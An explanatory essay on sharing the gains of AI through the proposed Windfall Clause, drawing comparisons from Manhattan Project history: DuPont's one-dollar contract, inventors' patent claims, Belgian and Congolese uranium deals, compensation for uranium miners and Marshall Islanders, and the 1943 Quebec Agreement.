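# Sharing the gains of transformative technology: the Windfall Clause, the Manhattan Project and other cases

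## The Windfall Clause and the kinds of gain that can be shared

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract under which a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) promises to donate part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. The company makes the promise before anyone knows whether such profits will come or who will earn them. "Extremely large" means roughly a yearly profit of at least 1% of gross world product, the total economic output of all countries in a year. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), who worked out the idea in *The Windfall Clause*, found no company in history that had earned so much.

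The Clause is one form of benefit sharing, which means deliberate efforts to give part of a technology's gains to people or countries outside the group that controls it. No company has yet earned a windfall of this size from AI, so anyone designing or judging such a scheme has to look at who had promised what, and who received anything, when earlier technologies produced gains.

### From a principle to a contract

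The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he proposed a "common good principle", under which anyone who builds machines far more capable than people should do so only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He wanted people to adopt the principle early. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that collaboration benefits from starting before anyone knows who will gain most from it, but that starting then is hard because few people yet think the project important. Bostrom thought a general norm was about as much as was feasible at that stage, but he gave an example of how a firm might honour it, which he already called a "windfall clause". Shareholders would keep everything up to a ceiling of, say, a trillion dollars a year, and all of humanity would share the excess evenly.

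Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI turned that suggestion into a legal design. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe presented the work as serving Bostrom's principle. He called the Clause an "ex ante commitment", meaning that firms agree to it before any of them comes close to extreme profits. A court could in theory enforce the agreement.

O'Keefe and colleagues described a future they thought unlikely but not implausible. In it, AI systems replace most human labour. A few firms, helped by their data and scale, take most of the market, and income moves from wages to their shareholders. Poor countries can no longer use cheap labour and factories to escape poverty, as others did. Ordinary taxes would mainly help citizens of the country that happened to host the winning firm, so O'Keefe and colleagues wanted an international scheme.

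The company that signs the Windfall Clause, called the signatory, contracts with one or more distributors, which receive the money and spend it or pass it on. A formula called the windfall function sets how much the signatory owes at each level of profit. Small payments begin well before profits reach the 1% mark, so that both sides get some practice and the signatory cannot easily claim later that it never meant to be bound. The money is ultimately meant to benefit everyone, but the beneficiaries are not parties to the contract, and O'Keefe and colleagues left open how to divide the money among them.

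### Why a company might sign, and why early

A firm that signs the Windfall Clause benefits straight away. Customers may think better of the firm, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite studies that find a positive correlation between corporate social responsibility and financial performance. The benefit to recruitment may matter more, because good AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and some at Google and Microsoft have protested against their employers' projects. One study found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one.

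Promising to share the gains could also reduce a firm's risk of expropriation. A firm that took several per cent of the world's income while large numbers of people lost their jobs could expect governments to tax it heavily or seize its assets, and a foreign government would have little reason not to. A government would be less tempted to do this if the firm had already promised its citizens a share. A country that nationalised the firm would also anger all the other countries waiting for their shares.

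This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the research on reputation and wages concerns companies that spend money on good causes now, while a signatory might not spend anything for decades, if ever. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the goodwill depends on convincing people that the company intends to pay.

Against these benefits a board would set the expected cost: the sum owed if the windfall comes, multiplied by the chance that it comes, and discounted because the payments lie far in the future. O'Keefe and colleagues work through an example in 2010 dollars. A firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, and would then owe about $488 billion every year for ever. They shrink each payment by a tenth for every year of waiting:

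$488 billion × (0.9⁴¹ + 0.9⁴² + 0.9⁴³ + …) ≈ $65 billion

One per cent of that is about $650 million. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave away $414 million in the same dollars. (The more usual way to discount at 10% is to divide by 1.1 for each year, which gives nearer $1.1 billion. That is still a sum a large technology company could carry.)

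The same arithmetic shows why the date of signing matters so much. If the firm has a 10% chance of a windfall instead of 1%, and the windfall is ten years away instead of forty-one, the expected cost is about $170 billion. A board would probably not accept that for the sake of good press and easier hiring. O'Keefe and colleagues call the project "time-sensitive" because once a firm sees a clear prospect of a windfall, the promise becomes expensive and the firm is less likely to make it. They also argue for haste on political grounds, because people bargain better while the economy is calm than when some have become vastly richer and others resent it, and because a company that already holds the windfall can spend part of it on fighting a tax.

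If directors look after their shareholders, a firm should become less willing to sign the Windfall Clause as its chance of a windfall rises. A signature is then mild evidence that the firm will never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this while answering a different objection, that signing would look like boasting. The scheme delivers money only if several firms sign while they still cannot tell who will win, and one of them then wins.

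They acknowledged other weaknesses. Investors might prefer a rival that had made no such promise, and the more public-spirited firms would then fall behind. A company with a true windfall would be among the most powerful actors in the world and might find ways to avoid complying with a court. Taxes set by democratic governments often have more legitimacy than a private contract, though O'Keefe and colleagues doubted that governments would agree to tax a windfall and share it globally. They were "not very confident" that companies should, all things considered, adopt the Clause, but they claimed that the idea deserved more work.

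Companies have since begun to make a different kind of promise. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*, reported in October that the AI company Anthropic would commit 5% of its shares to a new fund within the company, if its stockholders approved. Anthropic's valuation had come close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it could already expect a good part of the gain when it made the pledge. The fund would hold a stake in the company, whereas a distributor under a Windfall Clause has a claim on profits above a threshold. Anthropic has not yet decided who will benefit or who will choose the beneficiaries.

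### Money, products, the means of making them, and control

The owners of a technology can share more than money with outsiders. They can share its products, such as doses of a medicine, electricity from a reactor or the use of an AI system. They can share the means of making those products, such as machines, materials, patents and training. They can also share control, by giving outsiders a say in what they build, how fast they build it and who may use it. People can easily receive one of these without the others. A patient can take a cheap drug for life though her country never learns to make it, and a country can have the factory while a head office elsewhere decides what the factory produces.

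*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sets out three options for AI that match the first three kinds of gain.

- **Financial proceeds** are the money: cash transfers, shares in AI companies or a global fund. Recipients can spend cash on whatever they need most, which may have nothing to do with AI.
- **Access to AI systems** is a share in the products, through subsidies, lower prices in poor countries or models that anyone can download. Price is a real barrier. In January 2025 a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. But about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection, and a lower price does nothing for them.
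- **Development resources** are the means of making: computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train a model. Each is worth little without the others. A country that receives computing power still needs engineers, and in 2022 reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

The best option depends on the reason for sharing, and Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind the calls for it. The first is economic growth and better living standards in poorer countries, which cash or cheap access could serve directly. The second is technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests. Subscriptions to a foreign system do little for self-determination and may deepen dependence on the supplier, so a government with this aim will ask for computing power and training.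 The third is geopolitical. States that lead in AI can offer benefits to countries that accept common safety standards, or that side with them against a rival.

These motives can conflict, because a benefit that the giver can withdraw is useful for diplomacy but does little to make the recipient independent. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could break its commitments after the recipient had planned around them, leaving the recipient worse off than if it had been offered nothing.

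Money is clearly safer to share than the other kinds of gain. AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it can serve peaceful purposes or be used as a weapon, and sharing powerful systems or the means of building them makes both uses more widely available. In some models of competition, a gift of technology can also narrow the gap enough that a country far behind in AI joins a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. A credible promise of money could instead discourage racing by making it less bad to lose. This depends largely on the promise being credible, and Dennis and colleagues doubt that companies have strong incentives to share profits on a large scale by choice.

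The three options do not include control over AI. Dennis and colleagues treat influence over AI as something a country may gain once it has resources of its own. The Windfall Clause is narrower still, since it covers only money. O'Keefe and colleagues state that a signatory would give up profits but keep control of its AI, and that any shares it paid in would carry no votes. When someone raised this after his talk, O'Keefe granted that humanity might reasonably want collective control of the most advanced systems, but said that his project "just doesn't address it".

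One practical reason to leave control out is that directors who would tolerate a claim on improbable profits would probably fight an outside body that wanted a large voting stake. But whoever keeps control can affect every other kind of gain, by raising prices, cutting off access, or arranging the business so that the gains never show up as profit. O'Keefe named a version of this as a likely way for the scheme to fail. If a firm with a windfall came to serve its own insiders, and shareholders could no longer hold them to account, the benefits might stay inside the company.

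### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American government's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. The US Army ran it from 1942 to the end of 1946, with British and Canadian participation. It cost about $2 billion at the time and employed more than 100,000 workers at its peak. Industrial firms such as DuPont and Union Carbide operated the plants that produced plutonium and enriched uranium. Scientists, several of them refugees from Europe, designed the bomb at Los Alamos in New Mexico, and much of the uranium came from the Belgian Congo. In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The project's main product was the bomb, but it also produced reactor technology that might provide a new source of power, patents, and commercial profits for some suppliers, among them Union Minière, which mined the Congolese uranium.

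If every Manhattan Project contractor had signed a Windfall Clause in 1942, the rest of the world would have received next to nothing, because the bomb had no market price and earned nobody a profit on anything like the scale of the world economy. The gains that mattered were power over other states and the knowledge of how to build the bomb. Part of a weapon's value to its owner also lies in other people not having one, whereas a medicine works just as well when more people take it. AI could turn out to resemble either, and a promise to share profits would be worth much more if it resembles the medicine.

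### Drawing a lesson from a past case

Four questions help compare a past case with the Windfall Clause. Did the promise to share come before the gains? Who could have enforced it? What did people actually receive? How does AI differ from the technology involved?

When Google filed to sell shares to the public in 2004, it announced that it intended to give its foundation about 1% of its equity and profits. Google was already making money by then, but most of its wealth came later. The promise was a statement of intent, so a charity would have had a weak case in court if Google had broken it. O'Keefe and colleagues report that Google followed through in 2005. This is some evidence that technology firms keep inexpensive promises, but a signatory to the Windfall Clause with a true windfall would owe a far larger share, and Google's example does not show whether a firm would pay that much.

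Working out how AI differs is usually the hardest part of comparing it with a past technology, and for nuclear technology there is a literature on the question. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and the differences they list are large. Inspectors can track uranium because it is a physical material, while AI is mostly software. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear research from early on. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, but AI has uses across the economy and changes faster than institutions can respond. Hiroshima also gave governments a shared sense of the danger, and researchers see no comparable agreement about AI.

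Hatz argues that the comparison is still worth making because many of its uses do not require the two cases to be closely alike. It provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry between states, widens the range of proposals that people will take seriously, and offers warnings. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, the United States proposed to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union refused, and one of the reviewed works concludes that a scheme which locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals. Designers of benefit-sharing schemes can use that warning even though chips differ from uranium.

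That defence covers some uses better than others. A bold proposal from 1946 can make a bold proposal today sound less eccentric, but it is no evidence that either would work. Hatz also left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely enough with a nuclear case or theory, which probably tilts the sample towards authors who had found one useful. Several things were going wrong at once in 1946, including the start of the Cold War, secrecy and disputes over sovereignty, and nobody can rerun the negotiations with better terms to see which of them made the plan fail. Some of the reviewed authors make this point about their own work, and add that the surviving records may be biased.

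More cases help with that, especially cases with different weaknesses. They are also needed because the works that Hatz reviewed deal mainly with the early control of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and safety regulation. Sharing the gains comes up chiefly as part of a bargain in which countries accept limits on what they build in return for benefits. Nuclear history is much less useful than the record of medicines, oil revenues and ordinary corporate pledges for judging whether a company will hand over money it promised before it was rich.

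## Listing who has a claim: companies, inventors, uranium suppliers and people harmed by the atomic bomb

Anyone dividing the money from a Windfall Clause needs to start by listing who has a claim. People can have a claim because they helped to make the technology, owned something its makers needed, or lost something as a result of it. For example, O'Keefe and colleagues mention that the money could compensate workers whom AI leaves unemployed through no fault of their own.

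The Manhattan Project had all these kinds of claimants. Several argued with the US government for years over what it owed them, leaving a good record of what each wanted and got.

### DuPont's one-dollar fee

The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

DuPont supplied gunpowder in the First World War, and critics later called it a war profiteer. In 1942 General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, appealed to the company's patriotism, but according to the Nuclear Museum, its president agreed only after a call from President Roosevelt. DuPont then insisted on the one-dollar fee and on giving all patents to the government. It also promised to stay out of the bomb business after the war, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

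DuPont gave up its profit but did not risk a loss, because the government covered the costs and, at DuPont's request, accepted responsibility for the unusual hazards of the work. According to Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*, a blog post that appears to quote Groves's memoir, the contract included the dollar fee "for purely legal reasons". In that account, the government paid the dollar soon after Japan's surrender, and its auditors then objected because the contract had not run its full term. Time reported years later that DuPont had only just collected it.

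When the government later asked DuPont for a hydrogen bomb plant, the company accepted the same terms, again without enthusiasm. Time's *How to Make a Buck* attributed this partly to fear of the old label "merchant of death".

This is decent evidence for one argument behind the Windfall Clause, that a firm will give up money to protect its reputation. But DuPont gave up only an ordinary contractor's fee, which is far smaller than a windfall, and the saving went to American taxpayers. Not every firm felt the same way. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Walter S. Carpenter's Interview*, DuPont's wartime president recalled that General Electric was "very anxious to take over" Hanford after the war.

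The one-dollar contract did settle DuPont's claim. It fixed the price and the ownership of the patents, so the company had no basis for later asking for a share of the nuclear industry.

### Inventors and their patents

Scientists had a better argument than DuPont for a share in any later gains, since patents exist to give inventors a share. The government moved early to prevent such claims. Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* describes a patent office inside the Manhattan Project that had registered more than 5,600 inventions by January 1947 and secretly filed some 2,100 patent applications, covering every stage from raw ore to finished bomb. Wellerstein, a historian, told a radio reporter in a story carried by WVIA (2008) that the government wanted "a patent monopoly on an entire brand new industry".

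Officials worried that a private inventor or someone abroad might patent a key process first, or that a scientist with a patent might use it to influence what the government did with the bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to do that with his rights in the first reactors. Groves told him to sign them over or leave the project, and Szilard signed. The official history of the Manhattan District, the army organisation that ran the project, traces the policy to a presidential directive. The directive led the District to put a clause assigning patent rights to the government into all later contracts.

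Prewar inventions were harder to deal with because their owners had not signed any such clause. The government used them and promised to pay later. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti 2006) follows the patent on one of these inventions from 1938 to 1953.

In 1934 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues in Rome discovered that neutrons slow down when they pass through a hydrogen-rich substance, such as paraffin, and that slow neutrons are much better at making other elements radioactive. The group applied for an American patent in 1935 and received it in 1940. By then Fermi was in the United States, and in December 1942 he used slow neutrons to run the first nuclear reactor. Larger reactors using the same principle made plutonium for the atomic bomb.

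In October 1945 Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office, agreed on a price of about $900,000, but the money did not come. In June 1946 the inventors' lawyer lowered the minimum to $450,000, which did not produce a payment either. Congress then created a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, to take over from the army, and the inventors had to start again with a new compensation board that did not begin work until 1949.

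The commission's lawyer denied that the process was essential for making bomb material. He also argued that Italy's peace treaty ruled out claims by the inventors who were still Italian citizens, and that Fermi could not claim because he sat on one of the commission's advisory committees. In 1950 the inventors' business agent, Gabriello Giannini, sued for $10 million, partly to attract press coverage. Within a month Bruno Pontecorvo, one of the inventors, had fled to the Soviet Union, and the rest were ready to settle for whatever they could get.

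The commission paid $300,000 in 1953, a third of the price Bush had agreed to. Each inventor kept about $28,000 after tax, except Pontecorvo, who received nothing. Physics Today's *Patent Claim Settled* (1953) reported that the payment was partly for "infringing use" of the patent, so the government paid for a use of the process that its lawyer had disputed four years earlier.

Secrecy weakened the inventors' position. During the war, Fermi and his colleague Emilio Segrè knew why the patent had become so valuable, but they could not tell their own agent without breaking the Espionage Act. After the war, the commission's lawyer could see how the government had used the process, and he acknowledged in print that claimants were largely without this information. Anyone with a claim to a share of a company's profits would face a similar problem if only the company could see the accounts.

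Britain made a more generous promise to two physicists from France, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski. Turchetti notes that they assigned their fission patents to the British programme in return for more than double their previous salaries and a promise of 14% of the profits from the patents' use.

Among the Americans, Segrè, Glenn Seaborg and two colleagues at Berkeley received the most, $100,000 each from the commission in the mid-1950s. They had worked out much of the chemistry of plutonium before they had a government contract. Wellerstein thinks their patents would have been worth much more in a commercial market.

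The two awards total $700,000, which Turchetti gives as the full amount the commission paid for atomic patents. IP Mall's *Incentives & Awards*, a government review from the 1970s, lists four major settlements rather than Turchetti's two, but the total is still under $1 million, for inventions used in billions of dollars' worth of reactors and enriched uranium.

Once the commission owned the patents, it could license firms such as General Electric and Westinghouse to sell reactors and radioactive isotopes. Turchetti reports that foreign governments spent at least $20 billion on American nuclear products in the decade after 1953. The inventors' $700,000 is less than 0.005% of that, though their prewar contracts had promised them at least 5% of revenue. The comparison is a little unfair, because the buyer of a reactor also pays for steel, fuel and engineering. But Turchetti's broader point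 that public ownership of the patents mostly helped the large firms able to use them holds up well.

### Union Minière and the cheque that the governor refused

Before the war, the Belgian company Union Minière mined the ore at Shinkolobwe in the Congo for its radium, and uranium was a by-product of little value. According to Big Think, the Manhattan Project bought only the uranium in the 1,200 tons of ore that the company had shipped to New York, and promised to return the sludge containing the radium. A Department of Energy record of a May 1943 contract gives a price of just over a dollar a pound.

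By 1946 the company's profits from this had become so large that they were a political liability, and the company was worried about criticism and nationalisation. It offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare in the Congo, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to how much money the company had made. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the offer as a precedent for the Windfall Clause.

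This is a strange precedent because the firm did not distribute anything, although O'Keefe and colleagues introduce it as a case of a firm "distributing massive, unexpected profits to support social welfare". The firm also made its offer after it had the profits, so there was no advance commitment to hold it to.

The episode supports the argument about expropriation, since a firm that feared nationalisation tried to gain some protection by sharing. It also shows that a willing donor is not enough. The only body that could accept the money for the Congolese was a colonial administration that had its own reasons for keeping quiet, and the Congolese could not overrule it. A signatory to the Windfall Clause would at least have a contract with a distributor whose job was to accept the money, though the beneficiaries would still depend on the distributor to act in their interest.

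The colony eventually got some of the profits by taxing uranium. In June 1947 it imposed a retroactive tax of 60 francs per kilo, which it raised to 85 francs from May 1948. The Belgian government later described the tax as "a loss of legitimate profit suffered by the Union Minière shareholders" in a memorandum that appears in the American archives as the State Department's *Statement of the Position of the Government of Belgium*.

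### Belgium's share "on equitable terms"

Belgium itself had a written claim. Spaak (1944), in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador*, set out an agreement with the United States and Britain in September 1944. Belgium agreed to ensure delivery of ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide. It also gave the two governments first refusal on all the Congo's uranium until that contract ended and for ten years afterwards.

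Belgium received more than the price of the ore. Under Article 9(a), the American and British governments would admit Belgium to participation "on equitable terms" if they decided to use the ore as a commercial source of energy. This 1944 commitment, like the wartime promises to Britain, came before anyone knew whether atomic energy would ever make money.

The promise to Belgium was also easy to avoid. The American and British governments alone would decide when commercial use began, and the promise covered only ore they obtained under this agreement. The agreement did not define "equitable" or provide a way to settle disputes about it. Belgium could not go ahead alone, because Article 9(b) required American and British consent before it used the ore for energy. Article 10 made the whole agreement a military secret, so the Belgian parliament could not press for a benefit it did not know about.

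Secrecy soon became a problem for Belgian ministers as well. In August 1949 the prime minister, Gaston Eyskens, assured parliament that Belgium had no secret treaty to deliver uranium to anyone. According to a State Department record of later talks, the Belgian foreign minister and ambassador were both convinced that the 1944 arrangement was an "agreement" but not a "treaty". By March 1951 senators were asking about uranium in open session. Foreign minister Paul van Zeeland wrote to the American ambassador that he had given the senators an "evasive and dilatory reply" and could not keep doing so. The ambassador relayed this to Washington in *The Ambassador in Belgium (Murphy) to the Secretary of State* (Murphy, 1951).

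### Paying a share before there was anything to share

Talks on how to honour Article 9(a) had begun at the end of 1949, but nobody was selling atomic power, so Belgium had nothing to participate in. In April 1951 the American and British governments said, in the State Department's *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom*, that they could not carry out the article for some time. In keeping with its spirit, they offered technical help and $8 million over four years towards a Belgian atomic research programme. They proposed to pay the $8 million as a supplement to the price of the ore, equal to 40 cents a pound on an expected 20 million pounds.

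By then the Belgians wanted money for social and economic programmes in the Congo and for its defence as well. The two governments refused, citing the $68 million to $78 million they would be paying for the ore over the four years, at $3.40 to $3.90 a pound. They calculated that the Congo's export tax of 90 cents a pound would bring it $18 million of that. With the extra $8 million, the Belgian and Congo governments would receive $26 million directly.

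They argued that this was fair because uranium, unlike copper or tin, had no world market and hardly any commercial use, so its price had to start from the cost of production. They said they had also spent billions of dollars turning uranium into weapons that protected Belgium and, indirectly, the Congo, and had put or were about to put $13 million into the mine and its surroundings. Paying for welfare in the Congo would be a further expense for their taxpayers.

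Belgium replied in June that pricing by cost made sense only for materials that were plentiful or easy to replace. The Congo's ore was neither, and the mine might be empty by the end of the current contracts. Belgium also wanted to tax uranium as it taxed the Congo's other exports. Wartime officials had left the tax unsettled to hide uranium's importance, so the original price didn't include one.

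The Belgians' best evidence was the price of American ore. By Union Minière's calculations, the buyers were paying $2 to $2.50 a pound more for uranium from Colorado than for the Congo's. The Congo's ore would still be cheaper after a further tax of 200 francs a kilo, or about $1.80 a pound. If those calculations were right, the difference on 20 million pounds came to $40 million to $50 million, at least five times the $8 million on offer. The two governments were right that there was no open market, but only because they held first refusal on everything the Congo produced.

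### Who spoke for the Congo

Pierre Ryckmans, a former governor-general of the Congo who by then handled atomic energy for Belgium, argued the colony's case in Washington on 11 June 1951. The State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of Anglo-American-Belgian Representatives at the Department of State* (1951) record that Sir Christopher Steel, for Britain, said uranium had no commercial value and was used only for defence. Ryckmans replied that the whole Western world, including British and French colonies in Africa, was benefiting from the Congo's uranium in bombs. He thought the Congo, as the source of the uranium, should get some specific benefit of its own. He added that the ore would run out one day, and the colonial government would have to show the Congolese people what they had gained from it.

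That is a strong argument, and it does not depend on uranium having a market price. But Ryckmans was also negotiating for Belgium, and the minutes list three Belgian delegates and no Congolese. He proposed that the tax go to the Congo's treasury, which could then pay for atomic research in Belgium, arguing that research made uranium more valuable. Steel pointed out that by this reasoning American and British research benefited the Congo too. The Belgian memorandum had warned that hostile propaganda would call a bad settlement "economic imperialism". It asked that any public statement give the increase "the character of a profit by the Belgian Congo", even though part of the money would go to the programme in Belgium.

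Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, did not want any wording that showed the United States agreeing to a tax, because he expected Congress to provide the money more readily if he could describe the tax as already decided. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 578* (1951) records that a month later the commission approved a draft agreement and a joint announcement of more uranium revenue for the Congo and technical help for Belgium.

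A scheme that pays governments on behalf of their people can run into the same difficulty. A government has an incentive to cite its people's poverty when claiming the money, and then to spend some of it on something else.

### What Belgium and the Congo had by the end of the 1950s

Commercial nuclear power was close in November 1955, when Britain was building its first nuclear power station at Calder Hall. That month Britain and Belgium signed the UK government's *Agreement for Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955). The United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1956) also lists an agreement on civil uses between Belgium and the United States.

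The British agreement was much more specific than Article 9(a). Belgium would receive the technical information it needed to build power reactors at home, in the Congo and in Ruanda-Urundi (now Rwanda and Burundi). Belgian staff could work on the reactors at Calder Hall. Belgium could also buy uranium enriched to no more than 20%, well below weapons grade. Both governments intended the terms to be as favourable as those for any other major uranium supplier outside the Commonwealth, so Belgium could at least compare its terms with theirs.

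Britain could withhold any information it considered mainly military, and it took the British patent rights in anything Belgians invented as a result of seeing its classified information. The American and British buying agency was to have first option on 90% of the ore from Belgium and the Congo in 1956 and 1957, and on 75% for the next three years.

Eleven years after the promise of participation, Belgium had knowledge and a right to buy fuel, but no share in anyone's revenue from atomic power. It is hard to tell how much of this Belgium owed to Article 9(a), because the United States was by then helping many countries that had supplied no ore. An American report in the archive of ICAAD, an advocacy group, shows that Belgium received a $350,000 grant towards a research reactor in the same quarter as Austria and Israel.

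The Congo got a small research reactor at the university in Léopoldville, now Kinshasa. The industry news agency NucNet dates it to 1958 and says the United States helped build it "in return" for the wartime uranium. The 1944 agreement did not promise the Congo a reactor, so this looks more like a later gesture than the fulfilment of an obligation. A research reactor is useful for training scientists and making isotopes, but it does not supply a country with electricity. The Congo had exported thousands of tons of uranium, but by 1962, two years after independence, it was arranging to import nuclear material. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1962) included a letter about a proposed supply contract between the new government, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the American commission.

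### People harmed

The memoranda and minutes of 1951 discuss prices, taxes, defence and research at length, but they do not mention the health of the people who dug the ore. Uranium miners breathe radon, a radioactive gas, and those who spend years in badly ventilated mines are more likely to get lung cancer. The disease usually takes many years to appear, so miners may not know they have a claim until long after other people have divided the money.

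Many of the miners in the American Southwest were Navajo. Congress gave them a claim in 1990, when it passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act. The act provides fixed payments to uranium workers, and to people who lived downwind of nuclear tests, if they develop a listed disease. Claimants do not have to prove that radiation caused their disease, which would be almost impossible in a single case. The programme lapsed in 2024, and Congress renewed and widened it in 2025. It does not cover the Congolese who worked at Shinkolobwe, because it applies only to uranium work in the United States.

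The United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In the 1980s the two governments agreed on a fixed fund and a tribunal to decide claims for illness and damage to land. The tribunal awarded many times more than the fund contained, and the claimants have never received most of what they were awarded. The governments set the size of the fund before the tribunal assessed the damage, so the islanders bore the risk that the damage would be worse than expected.

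The table compares what the main claimants sought or could expect with what they got. Sums are in dollars of the time unless the table gives another year.

| Claimant | Promise, offer or claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Costs plus $1, with patents going to the government | Costs plus $1 |
| Fermi's group | About $900,000, agreed with Bush in 1945 | $300,000 in 1953 |
| Four plutonium inventors | Payment for patents from before their government contract | $100,000 each in the mid-1950s |
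| Union Minière | A price per pound of uranium, $1.45 in 1945 and $3.40 by early 1951 | Large profits, which the colony taxed from 1947 |
| Belgium | Participation in commercial energy "on equitable terms" | An offer of $8 million in 1951, then reactor information and a right to buy fuel in 1955 |
| Belgian Congo | Union Minière's cheque, worth $22–109 million in 2015 dollars | No cheque. Export tax worth a projected $18 million over four years from 1951, and a research reactor |
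| Uranium miners in the United States | No compensation programme until 1990 | Fixed payments for listed diseases |
| Uranium miners in the Congo | No claim under the American programme | Nothing from that programme |
| Marshall Islanders | Tribunal awards many times larger than the fund | A small part of the awards |

Bargaining power explains much of the pattern. DuPont could refuse to build the plant, and Belgium could obstruct future ore supplies. Fermi's group had a legal right, but the government was already using the invention and could wait. The miners had nothing to withhold once they had done the work.

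A Windfall Clause should treat people harmed by a company separately from other claimants, because the company owes them compensation whether or not it ever earns a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues define profit as income before income tax, so the company would normally pay damages as a cost before its obligation under the Clause was calculated. The contract should say that a signatory cannot also count damages towards that obligation. Otherwise, the company could meet part of its promise to humanity by paying compensation it already owed.

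## Writing the terms before the gains exist: wartime promises between America and Britain

Britain had a stronger claim than Belgium to a share in atomic energy, because its scientists had helped to start the project, and it received a written promise a year before Belgium did. The promise was the fourth clause of the Quebec Agreement, which President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill signed on 19 August 1943. Like the Windfall Clause, it dealt with commercial gains before there were any. Within three years Britain had no share in those gains and had lost most of its access to American knowledge.

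### What Britain contributed

In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in research on a uranium bomb. Kimball (2007), in *The Bomb and the Special Relationship*, describes how a paper by two refugee physicists led to a British government study, the MAUD report, which concluded that such a bomb was practical and could be ready by the end of 1943. The British gave the report to Roosevelt's science advisers, who then took the idea much more seriously. In October Roosevelt proposed to Churchill that they discuss the subject directly.

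Britain later gave up its own large-scale work. Clement Attlee, who succeeded Churchill as prime minister in 1945, wrote that Britain had helped the American project in the belief that it would have free access to the results. British scientists could then concentrate on radar and jet engines. Attlee was demanding those results at the time, so he had reason to stress the sacrifice. But the preamble to the Quebec Agreement supports him. In it, the two governments agreed that building the same plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources, and that the United States was bearing far more of the cost as a result.

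In June 1942 Roosevelt and Churchill first agreed to share information, but they did not write the agreement down. According to Kimball, this allowed the Americans running the project to be ignorant of the policy, or to pretend to be. In a February 1943 telegram, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, Churchill complained to Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins that the American War Department wanted news of British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs".

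Vannevar Bush's policy was to give information only to people who could use it to help win the war. Hopkins gave the British ambassador a different reason for the policy, saying that officials who expected to return to big business wanted to keep control of the commercial uses. Churchill came to Washington that May with studies for a separate British bomb.

### The fourth clause

In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, Britain agreed that the US President would set the terms on which the two countries dealt with "any post-war advantages of an industrial or commercial character". Churchill disclaimed any interest in those advantages beyond what the President considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world".

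The clause stated no amount and gave the President no deadline for specifying anything. It also left the decision to the side that would have to share its gains. A president who thought it fair to give Britain nothing could have done so without breaking the agreement. A Windfall Clause on these terms would oblige a company to donate whatever its chief executive thought right at the time.

Other parts of the agreement were more precise. Under the second clause, neither country could use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that on 4 July 1945 Britain consented to the use of the bomb against Japan, and *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) finds that the two governments respected this clause for the rest of the war. The wording helped, since anyone could check whether Britain had agreed.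 But the promise was also easy for the Americans to keep, because Churchill had no wish to object.

The agreement named a Combined Policy Committee, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, to settle disputes about its meaning. The governments controlled the committee, so it could not overrule any of them.

The fifth clause required scientists in the two countries to exchange all information about research in their own fields. For large plants, the committee would approve whatever exchange seemed necessary to finish the project quickly. The clause did not cover what would happen once the project was finished.

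### Why Churchill accepted it

Churchill apparently offered the concession himself. The State Department's *List of papers* shows that he sent draft terms to the American Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, in late July 1943. Bush later recalled that the post-war points came from a memorandum Churchill had prepared.

By disclaiming commercial interests, Churchill removed one reason for keeping Britain out. Many Americans suspected that Britain wanted their information for commercial use after the war. Kimball quotes the historian Robin Edmonds, who wrote that the Americans thought the British wanted "to cash in cheaply on an immense American enterprise", while the British thought the Americans wanted a monopoly.

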